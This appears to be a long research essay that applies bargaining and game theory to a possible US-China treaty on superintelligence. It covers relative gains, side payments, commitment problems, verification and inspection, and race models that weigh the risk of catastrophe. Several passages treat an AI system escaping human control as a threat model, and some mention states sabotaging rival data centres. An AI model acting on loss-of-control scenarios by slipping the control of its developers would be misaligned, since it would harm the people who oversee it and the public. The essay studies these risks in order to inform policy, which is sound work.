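Grieco's evidence against them comes from friendly countries. Studies that Grieco cites suggest that Europe's Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they bore too much of the burden and West Germany got too much of the gain. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation for most of two decades and came to accept it as it worried less about its share compared with Sweden's. These countries were not preparing to fight each other, so the cases suggest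 that k can matter even where it should be low. They don't show that k usually decides whether states cooperate, because a few selected cases can't show how many unequal deals states accepted without trouble.

The dispute about how often states worry about relative gains may not matter much for superintelligence. An AI lead over a military rival is both a positional good and a security matter, so it meets Keohane's condition as well as Lipson's. Grieco thought institutionalists could best prove their theory in military relations between East and West, because realists would find success there hardest to explain. Relations between the United States and China are now a similar case. Premise 3 is therefore better supported here than it would be in a dispute over fishing quotas.

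The institutionalists' better reply is that institutions can lower k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) argues that institutions provide information and make commitments more credible. The blog post accepts this but objects that the paper doesn't explain how. In an AI treaty, inspectors who could see the large clusters could lower k by giving each government earlier warning if the other tried to turn a gain into a weapon. Grieco would answer that knowing the size of a gap doesn't close it, though a side payment sometimes can.

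### What would make k high for superintelligence

A high k could reflect the prospect of a decisive military advantage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a modest lead in most technologies would not let either attack the other safely. A superintelligence might be different if it could find hidden missiles or disable the systems that launch them. The holder could then threaten its rival without much fear of retaliation. According to the blog post, the usual models of repeated cooperation no longer apply when one side can eliminate the other, because the loser gets no second round to punish the winner. A government that expected such an advantage would have a k far above 0.75.

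If better AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow into a large one. Suppose the leader starts at 4 units of capability and the follower at 3, and that the leader's better systems let it improve by 60% a year against the follower's 40%. After five years, the leader would have about 42 units and the follower about 16, so the lead would have grown from about 33% to 160%. A leader that gave up its lead in the first year would also lose this later growth.

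The short lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that leads aren't compounding between laboratories yet. Followers can copy methods, train on a rival model's answers and hire the rival's staff, all of which help them catch up. But as AI does more of the research, an American government could reasonably fear that leads will start to compound in the next few years.

In Lieshout's version of realism, states value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it, and they take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. A superintelligence that was decades away would therefore appeal to them less. But a leading state would probably see parity as a loss, and might gamble on the race to avoid it.

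Both reasons for a high k apply to a race that is still going on. If a ban reliably prevented superintelligence, neither state could get the decisive advantage, and an American lead in weaker models would be worth about as much as a lead in any other important technology. If Washington expected China to cheat, the lead would be insurance, because better models and more chips would help it detect a secret project and catch up with one. Washington might still sign an equal ban despite such doubts, but it would want a freeze that kept its lead instead of a common ceiling that let China draw level.

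## Bargaining power and the terms of a treaty

Premise 4 was that the state with the better alternative to a treaty has more influence over its terms. In the payoff table, having no treaty was worth 5 to the leader and 1 to the follower, so the leader can ask for more because it would do better without a deal. It could ask for tiered restrictions, but it could also accept an equal ban and ask for other concessions in return.

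### What the leader could ask for

The standard model of such bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should leave no gain unclaimed, for example, and two parties in identical positions should do equally well. Only one settlement meets all the conditions: the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If x is the leader's payoff and y the follower's, that product is

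(x − 5)(y − 1)

Suppose that neither state cares about the gap between them (k = 0), and that they can transfer payoff to each other as freely as cash. The equal ban is worth 8 to each, or 16 in all. Without a treaty they would have 6 between them, so the ban creates a surplus of 10. The product is largest if they split this surplus evenly, which gives the leader 5 + 5 = 10 and the follower 1 + 5 = 6. The Nash solution is therefore an equal ban plus a side payment of 2 from the follower to the leader. Tiers would create a surplus of only 4. (These figures and the ones below are illustrative calculations from the invented payoffs, and no published model contains them.)

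The payment is half the difference between the outside options. If both states expected 3 without a treaty, neither would have to pay the other.

A leader that cares about the gap is harder to satisfy. A payment of p raises its payoff by p and widens the gap by 2p, so by Grieco's formula the ban is worth 8 + p(1 + 2k) to the leader. Tiers are worth 7 + 4k. The two are equal when

p = (4k − 1) / (1 + 2k)

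| k | Payment that makes the ban as good as tiers | Payment that makes the ban as good as no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Extremely high | almost 2 | almost 2 |

At k = 0.5, a payment of half a unit makes the leader indifferent between the ban and tiers. Even an extremely sensitive leader would need no more than 2 units. A payment of 2 puts the leader 4 units ahead of the follower, as under tiers, and leaves both states 3 units better off than they would be under tiers. It is still the Nash solution if both states have the same k.

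Fearon (1998) argues more generally, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that worry about relative gains can block a deal only if the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present balance of power. Grieco replied that it was implausible to expect states to routinely settle such worries by bargaining. He may be right that such bargaining is difficult, but that is no reason why the leader's share must take the form of tiers.

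A leader's advantage thus explains why it wants better terms than the follower, but it does not show that those terms must be tiers. Tiers are only one way to favor the leader, and in this example they are wasteful because they produce 10 units in total, while the ban produces 16.

### What could pay for a lead

The calculation assumes that the follower has something to offer, but what that would be is unclear. If the United States values its lead as protection against China, then money, the obvious candidate, helps only if it buys the same kind of protection. A payment to the US Treasury also wouldn't compensate the companies that had to stop training.

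Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a former practice among European powers called "compensation". When a state gained territory, its rivals expected it to let them gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. In AI, the equivalent source of power might be chips, chipmaking equipment or a better position under the treaty.

Tiered restrictions are compensation of this kind. They have an advantage over money because the leader already holds its models and chips, so it doesn't have to trust the follower to deliver anything. But an equal ban on superintelligence that left everyone's chips alone would have much the same advantage, since the United States would keep its lead in computing power. The leader would need separate compensation for the chips only if the ban also took them away or neutralized them.

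*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate obstacle to agreement. A lead in AI might be such a prize, because only one state can be ahead. Suppose that the United States would win a race to a controllable superintelligence three times out of four. The United States and its rival could instead draw lots at those odds, and both would do better on average because they would save the cost of racing. In practice, the loser would ignore the result and start building, so the obstacle is that neither state can commit itself to the draw.

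### Promises that power can undo

The same difficulty affects any payment that the follower makes over several years. Once the follower has caught up, it may see no reason to keep paying, and the leader can foresee this before signing.

Fearon used this problem in 1995 to explain why a declining state might start a war it would rather avoid. It may attack even if it never expects the rising state to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but there was little point, because once it was stronger it could have pursued a more aggressive policy there and Austria would have had to accept it.

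Powell turned the idea into a general condition. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by acting at once. The rising state can hand over everything it has now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than its new strength would win. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the surplus that an agreement creates.

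In the worked example, the surplus is 10 and the follower's outside option is 1. Suppose that option rose above 11 under the ban. Ignoring discounting, the follower would then insist on more than 11 of the 16 units, leaving the leader less than the 5 it can get with no treaty, so no promise by the follower could make the ban attractive to the leader.

Catching up is much less serious than overtaking. If the follower caught up, it might stop paying, and each state would have 8. A leader with k = 0 would still prefer this to no treaty, but a leader with k = 1 would not, because it values having no treaty at 9. The leader with k = 1 would need to be paid at the start, or in a form that the follower could not take back.

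A follower that secretly built a superintelligence might far surpass the leader. If it could control the system, its outside option might be worth nearly all 16 units, and the leader might be unable to retaliate.

The speed of the shift also matters. Powell considers states that bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights. If each small concession changes the chance of victory only a little, the states can keep adjusting the border without ever fighting. War becomes certain only if the states are patient enough and a concession makes the chance of victory jump by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points. Powell thinks territory rarely produces a jump this large, but a superintelligence might. A treaty that let China close a three-month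 gap over several years would probably not produce such a jump, unless the gap was about to determine who built a superintelligence.

War in these models stands for any costly way of securing an advantage before it fades. For a leading AI state, the nearest equivalent is to keep racing. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to actual war and sees a significant risk of a pre-emptive one before any state gets superintelligence. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection also applies to racing, which helps the leader only if it produces a lasting advantage.

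Commitment problems also count against a tiered treaty. If the treaty let the leader continue toward superintelligence, the leader's power might jump, and nobody could then hold it to an earlier promise to share the benefits or respect Chinese interests. China would therefore have reason to refuse tiers, for the same reason that the United States fears a secret Chinese project under a ban. Premise 4 doesn't resolve this, because the leader's better outside option lets it demand more but doesn't make its promises believable.

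A payment to the leader can weaken the ban. In Fearon's 1998 model, a lopsided deal between equally powerful states is harder to enforce than a balanced one, because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. A weaker state will tolerate worse terms, since it would suffer more if the deal collapsed. But a follower that was catching up would become less tolerant each year. A payment of 2 that it agreed to make in the first year might become its main reason to break the treaty by the fifth.

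### Inspection that gives too much away

Inspectors who could detect a secret project early might also learn things that make the inspected state less safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow.

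In the model, deals fail only because of this conflict. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspection as thorough as necessary. Coe and Vaynman also point out that even a government that wants nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. So its ambition alone doesn't explain why it refuses a deal that would save both sides money.

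By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programs had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

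Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies could count them in the dockyards. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to military ones. Only intrusive inspection could have verified a limit, and Britain opposed such inspection, partly because it feared revealing how small its stocks of war material had become.

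AI is more like aircraft than battleships because it has both civilian and military uses. The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma states face with such technology, which is that they may want to limit its military use but don't want to lose valuable civilian uses. A ban on superintelligence would also need very close monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating changes the balance more when the other side has none. If one controllable superintelligence could decide a conflict, inspectors would have to detect every one.

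Both governments would have reasons to fear verification. The United States would worry about exposing its companies' training methods, which could help China catch up or even overtake it in secret. China would worry about its data centers, because a full list of their locations and weak points would let the United States check compliance but would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. The deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues relies on threats of this kind, so Beijing would have reason to take the risk seriously.

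Better inspection techniques can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The treaty that followed allowed inspection of fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. A comparable device for AI would report the size of a training run without revealing its code or data. However, both governments would have to trust the device, and it would help only at sites that inspectors knew about.

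A neutral inspectorate could also report violations and nothing else. But each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, and the history of the inspections in Iraq gives reason for doubt.

Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for nearly 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented, but the cases are good evidence that a state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing to hide about the forbidden weapon. If a leading state refused to open its data centers, that would therefore not prove that it wanted superintelligence, or even that it opposed an equal ban.

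### Holding out for better terms

Even if both states trusted the inspectors, they would have to choose among many possible treaties. In a 1991 study of international communications, Stephen Krasner argued that this is the more common problem: states can see several deals that would benefit them all but disagree about which to adopt, and power largely decides which one they choose. Fearon thinks most cooperation involves both a dispute over terms and a problem of enforcement, but he agrees about the effect of power. In a version of the 1998 model in which neither state knows how much delay harms the other, the state that is harmed less holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers.

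A treaty that will last makes states hold out longer still, because better terms are worth more if a state will enjoy them for decades. In Fearon's basic model, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is what a state gains each year by getting its preferred deal instead of its rival's. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which states discount the future. If x − y is 1, each cost is 5 and r is 10%, the average delay is one year. If r falls to 2%, the delay rises to five years. These are the model's slowest outcomes, and states may well agree sooner. But the result is a problem for a ban meant to last until superintelligence is safe, because a longer-lasting ban is more valuable but also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms.

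The early Cold War fits the model fairly well. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to exhaust its resources first. An American official who expected chip controls to gradually weaken China could reason the same way today.

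Shorter agreements should be easier to reach, because states gain less by holding out for a better deal when the deal lasts only a few years. A ban that came up for renewal every three years would lower the stakes of the first negotiation, though the leading state could use each renewal to reopen the terms.

Tingley finds that the more a state values the future, the more reason it has to make a wasteful choice now to avoid losing bargaining strength later. A far-sighted American government might therefore find an equal ban harder to accept than a short-sighted one would, if it expected the ban to weaken its bargaining position.

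Some states can also change what happens to those that refuse. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a group of states may be able to go ahead with a new arrangement by themselves. The states left out cannot return to the old arrangement, so they may join the new one even if they preferred the old. Fearon gives the example of the Single European Act of 1986. When talks with Britain stalled, the French and German leaders raised the prospect of a free trade area without it.

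The United States has more bargaining power over tiers than over a ban. It could restrict chips together with the other countries in the supply chain, whether or not China agreed, but it could not ban superintelligence everywhere without China. The threat to exclude a state is strong only if the others can do without it, so it is weak against China in negotiations over a ban. Tiers are therefore easier for Washington to get, which gives it a reason to prefer them apart from how much it values them.

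The threat of an allied tier could also improve the leader's terms under an equal ban. Suppose allied chip controls raised the leader's outside option from 5 to 6 and lowered the follower's from 1 to 0. The Nash solution would then give the leader 11 and the follower 5, and the follower's payment would rise from 2 to 3. American chip controls might therefore be a substitute for a treaty or a way to get better terms in one, and an observer could not tell which from the controls alone.

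### Is a lead of months enough?

All of this assumes that the leader has a real advantage to bargain with. An American lead of about three months in general capability may be too short to provide one. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over a comprehensive nuclear test ban for six years when they settled for a partial one in the summer of 1963. Six years is about 24 times as long as China would need to match the models that existed when talks began. Beijing might reasonably refuse to make concessions over a lead that will have disappeared before anyone signs a treaty.

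In the worked example, a small lead might mean outside options of 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 5 and 1, which would reduce the Nash payment to 0.5. The leader would also lose less from parity, so the objection weakens the case for tiers as well as the leader's ability to insist on them.

A state that is three months behind can stay three months behind for years if the leader keeps improving its models. A three-month lead may be trivial while both states are selling chatbots, but decisive if one of them is about to build a superintelligence it can control. China would find the American advantage in chips harder to remove during a negotiation than a lead in models, so chips are probably a more durable source of bargaining power.

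The two governments may disagree about what the lead is worth. Fearon describes two states that could fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain of winning, each will demand at least $80, and no division can satisfy them both. The same could happen with the 16 units that a ban creates. If Washington expects to get 10 units without a treaty and Beijing expects to get 7, they would need 17 between them, so no ban will be better than racing for both, even with side payments.

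Such optimism is easy to sustain in AI because laboratories keep some of their best models private. Both governments could exaggerate what they have, and each would know that the other might be doing so. Washington could try to prove its lead by letting Chinese experts test an unreleased American model, but the test might help them build a similar one.

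## How the risk of a shared catastrophe changes the leader's choice

The payoffs so far left out any disaster that would strike both states. This omission matters because most people who want an equal ban want it to prevent such a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in an arms race "humanity could lose control over artificial intelligence altogether". The main objection to the argument for tiers is that, if this happened, it would make little difference whether an American or a Chinese laboratory had been ahead.

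### Adding ruin to the payoff table

In the earlier table, the leader got 7 from tiers and 8 from an equal ban. Suppose that tiers let the leader continue toward superintelligence, with a chance p that the attempt ruins both states and leaves each with 0. A leader with sensitivity k to the gap then values tiers at

(1 − p)(7 + 4k)

The ban carries no such risk and is still worth 8. The leader prefers tiers only while p is below about 11% if k = 0.5, or below about 27% if k = 1. A leader that fears its rival more will accept a higher risk of catastrophe to stay ahead.

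Whether the leader would refuse the ban depends on the risk without a treaty. If racing were safe, a leader with k = 1 would value no treaty at 9 and the ban at 8, so it would refuse the ban. But suppose an open race carries a 20% chance of ruin, and tiers carry only 10% because the leader has less need to hurry. Tiers are then worth 9.9, the ban 8 and no treaty 7.2. The leader still prefers tiers, but it would sign the ban if the alternative were a race. It can therefore take much less shared risk to make a leader accept the ban than to make the ban its first choice.

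These thresholds are probably too high. A payoff of 0 is only one unit worse than what the follower gets without a treaty, and extinction would surely be much worse than second place. If extinction is worth −20 to each state, the leader with k = 0.5 stops preferring tiers at a risk of about 3%, and the leader with k = 1 at about 10%.

### When a likely winner would still sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a similar trade-off. Their proposal is to build devices into AI chips that could prove how a state had used them, and an appendix asks when two powers would keep an agreement that relied on such devices. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Keeping the agreement is better than breaking it if

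U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, and P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie use U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. The agreement then holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning stays below 0.74. They expect quick detection to keep that chance closer to 0.5, because the other side would start racing soon afterwards.

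The same inequality applies to a leader deciding whether to join, with its chance of winning an open race in place of P(W|D). Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance might join. With the numbers in their example it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. Without concessions, it would join only if P(doom) exceeded about 17%. But they point out that the follower could offer concessions, and in this example any worth more than 0.08 to the leader would be enough.

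The inequality gives the following minimum risks for other leaders:

| Value of winning, U(W) | 60% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | joins at any risk | joins at any risk | 12% |
| 1.5 | joins at any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 47% |
| 4 | 58% | 69% | 74% |

The value the leader places on victory matters at least as much as its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think this value, U(W), would be near 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values every extra unit of territory and resources equally. A state with the higher U(W) could refuse an equal ban even if it thought a race was more likely than not to end in disaster.

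The model also treats defeat as no better than extinction, which makes racing look worse than it is. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 21%.

Another result is that above a certain level of risk, no lead is large enough to make racing worthwhile. (The appendix gives this threshold as 1/U(W), but the inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W), or about 33% in the example.) Aarne and Petrie don't believe this result, because a state that was sure to win could slow down and spend part of its lead on safety. This is also the best safety argument for tiers, since holding followers back would give the leader time to be careful, but it assumes the leader would use the time that way.

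### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a detailed case that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve states' own interests. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once between racing and pausing. The result depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the two states, which is 0 at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. (It has nothing to do with the W in Grieco's formula.)
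- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win. At C = 2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about who will win. If it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Racing therefore makes a state faster but adds a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

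P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the follower with probability 1 − P. Let L be a state's own chance of losing in that case, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state will pause too as long as

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If its rival races, it will pause only if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds at parity are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race, in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, in the Trust world, each state pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.86, in Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead. In it, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

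At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The follower now pauses alongside the leader only if C is at least 3.56. If the follower pauses, the leader's threshold is negative, so it pauses too, however small C is. If the follower races, the leader pauses only if C is at least about 1.35. Racing against a paused follower would raise the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 97%, which isn't worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The follower could raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader.

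If these results applied to an equal ban, they would contradict the argument for tiers, because the leader would be easy to persuade and the follower would hold out.

### A pause that keeps the lead

But the moratorium in this model is temporary. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them eventually builds superintelligence even if both pause. Pausing removes the risk of catastrophe and leaves the leader's 88% chance of winning intact, so a leader would welcome it.

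An equal ban would remove the prize as well. Suppose it is permanent and worth 0.5 to each state, an even split of the value of a safe win. The calculation below, which Roussel and colleagues don't make, compares such a ban with a mutual race. With W = 1, the race is worth

sP − (1 − s)C

to the leader. At a gap of 0.2 that is about 0.75 − 0.15C, so the leader prefers the ban only if C is at least about 1.66. The race is worth about 0.10 − 0.15C to the follower, which therefore prefers the ban at any C. The leader has become the holdout.

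| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | C at which the follower joins a pause | C at which the leader prefers a lasting ban to a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | any |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.56 | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 3.93 | 2.06 |

The last two columns cover different decisions. The follower's figures show when it would keep to a pause rather than race while the leader paused. If the only alternative were a mutual race, both states would prefer the pause at any C. The leader's figures show when it would agree to a lasting ban instead of racing.

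A state willing to sign the ban could still gain by breaking it. If it raced secretly while its rival complied, it would presumably be certain to win, which would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C to it. For both the leader and the follower, this is more than the 0.5 from keeping the ban unless C is above 2.33. If C were 2, both would sign the ban but also want to cheat, so they would need inspectors.

The same formulas can show how a leader worried enough about catastrophe to accept a ban could still prefer tiers. Suppose a treaty held the follower back, and the leader used the extra time to cut its risk from 15% to 5%. Tiers would then be worth 0.95 − 0.05C to the leader, which is more than the ban if C is below 9. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would refuse the ban if it put C below 1.66, accept the ban but prefer tiers if it put C between 1.66 and 9, and prefer the ban if it put C above 9.

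The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the leader valued the ban at 0.7, perhaps because the leader would keep its advantage in chips, it would accept the ban at any C above about 0.3. If it valued the ban at only 0.3, C would have to be at least about 3.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Most other models of the race treat the two states as equals. Researchers use them to examine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

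Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple test. The first country to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and reckless development by either costs both of them c. If one country proceeds cautiously while the other accelerates, the cautious one has a chance x of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

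and a trust dilemma if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost of 1 would leave both countries racing, and a cost of 5 would let both hold back if they trusted each other. Mutual racing remains stable in either case, because once the rival accelerates, a country pays c whatever it does and might as well try to win.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI and that the countries can agree only to build it more carefully. Like the model of Roussel and colleagues, theirs does not treat cooperation as a ban. The result is therefore more relevant to a safety agreement between competitors than to a treaty that ends the competition.

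They also consider a race over many rounds, in which the countries earn returns from weaker AI until AGI arrives. If h is the chance that it arrives in a given round, and caution earns G more per round than accelerating alone, a country will stick to caution when

[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G

With c = 1 and G = 0.2 in the example above, caution holds if h is 10% but fails if it is 50%. A leader that would accept limits while superintelligence seems far off may therefore reject them once it believes its laboratories are about to succeed.

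*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing undermine the case for it. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believed this might attack data centers before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own government. The paper concludes that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to.

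This objection applies to tiers as well as to an open race. Tiers might reduce the danger of haste, but if China believed that a treaty would let the United States build a decisive weapon, it would have the same reason to attack as it would without a treaty.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building is the safer choice. A ban would reverse this if inspection cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Even an imperfect ban would therefore be safer for a government whose sole aim is survival, as long as it made a rival's project less likely than a disaster at home.

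Even without a ban, such a government could choose to hold back. Holding back would be safer than building if Chinese domination were less than about 44% as bad as extinction and a Chinese project carried the same 10% risk of losing control.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a game in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The paper then changes three of these payoffs to reach a trust dilemma. It lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, but racing is still the best choice for both states. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that even the first state to build AGI may not be far enough ahead to dominate others, especially if rivals can steal or sabotage its models. Finally, it raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation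 has benefits of its own. Only then does each state clearly prefer to hold back when the other does.

To choose restraint, a state therefore has to believe that a race would be terrible and also doubt that winning alone would be much better than restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank outcomes, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Both states get the same payoffs in their tables, so the tables can't show whether a leader would be harder to persuade than a follower.

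The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) includes the size of the risk. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If winning is worth 1 and ruin −D, a state has no reason to build alone once the risk of ruin exceeds

1 / (1 + D)

The threshold at which risk deters a state from building is 10% if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to Hunter Ash's claim that only a risk well above 50% could deter a state. That would be true only if ruin were no worse than winning is good.

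The size of a state's lead has no effect on this threshold, because a state that races alone wins anyway. But according to the post, a leading state may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is low. For example, if the leader would win 80% of the time, and losing is worth −1 and ruin −9, it prefers the race when the risk is below about 6%. Between 6% and 10%, it would prefer the pause but still be tempted to cheat, and above 10% it would have no reason to cheat. As in the recalculation for a lasting ban, the lead affects whether a state will sign but not how tempted it is to cheat.

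Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that conditions for cooperation between the United States and China could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. Without those risks, a one-time game between the two ends in mutual sabotage, and new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse.

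### How long a pause can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower, and finds that a lead may also help an agreement last. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to draw on, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. That delay gives the leader time to respond if it discovers the follower has been cheating.

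The warning time shrinks even if both states comply, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret project could use it. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both states also do verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

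A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This gives the leader another reason to prefer a freeze to a common ceiling, though it doesn't support letting the leader continue toward superintelligence. It also suggests that Washington would worry about a treaty that limited training but let China build as many chips as it liked.

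Gan's model also assumes that both states keep their relative positions during the pause. The six months in Gan's example is roughly twice the lag between the best closed and open-weight models in late 2026. If China is that close behind, the United States might have much less warning than the example allows.

### Which inputs are guesses

All of these models assume a chance of catastrophe rather than measuring it. Aarne and Petrie's 10% and the 15% that Roussel and colleagues use both draw on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. The survey asked about advanced AI in general, not about a race between two governments, so both figures had to be adjusted from its results. Gan takes 75% for development at full speed from an AI Futures Project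 scenario and uses 25% as a lower case.

The leader's choice depends heavily on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. In the recalculated model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning accepts a lasting ban if C is at least 1.66 and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 5%, C has to be at least 6.7, and if it is 1%, at least 37. A president who thought the danger remote might refuse the ban even if they considered extinction vastly worse than defeat.

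How much governments value winning is just as uncertain. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and government declarations as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. But a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity can't show whether an American president would put C at 1 or 10.

A government that comes to see superintelligence as more dangerous may also come to see it as more powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the forum post quotes, argues that a government convinced enough of superintelligence to fear it will also realize that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently. Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite lesson, because losing control of a more powerful system is more dangerous. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the government believes its engineers could control the system. If it does, the system's greater power is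 mainly a reason to build it.

### When the two states disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. In practice, Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about the risk, since they rely on different experts and can't see each other's best models.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one confident state is enough to start a race. In the example where the gain from accelerating is 2, suppose one country puts the shared cost at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The confident country accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried country would get 6 if both were cautious, but because its rival will accelerate, it expects −1 from staying cautious and 1 from accelerating. It therefore accelerates too, even though it considers the race a terrible mistake.

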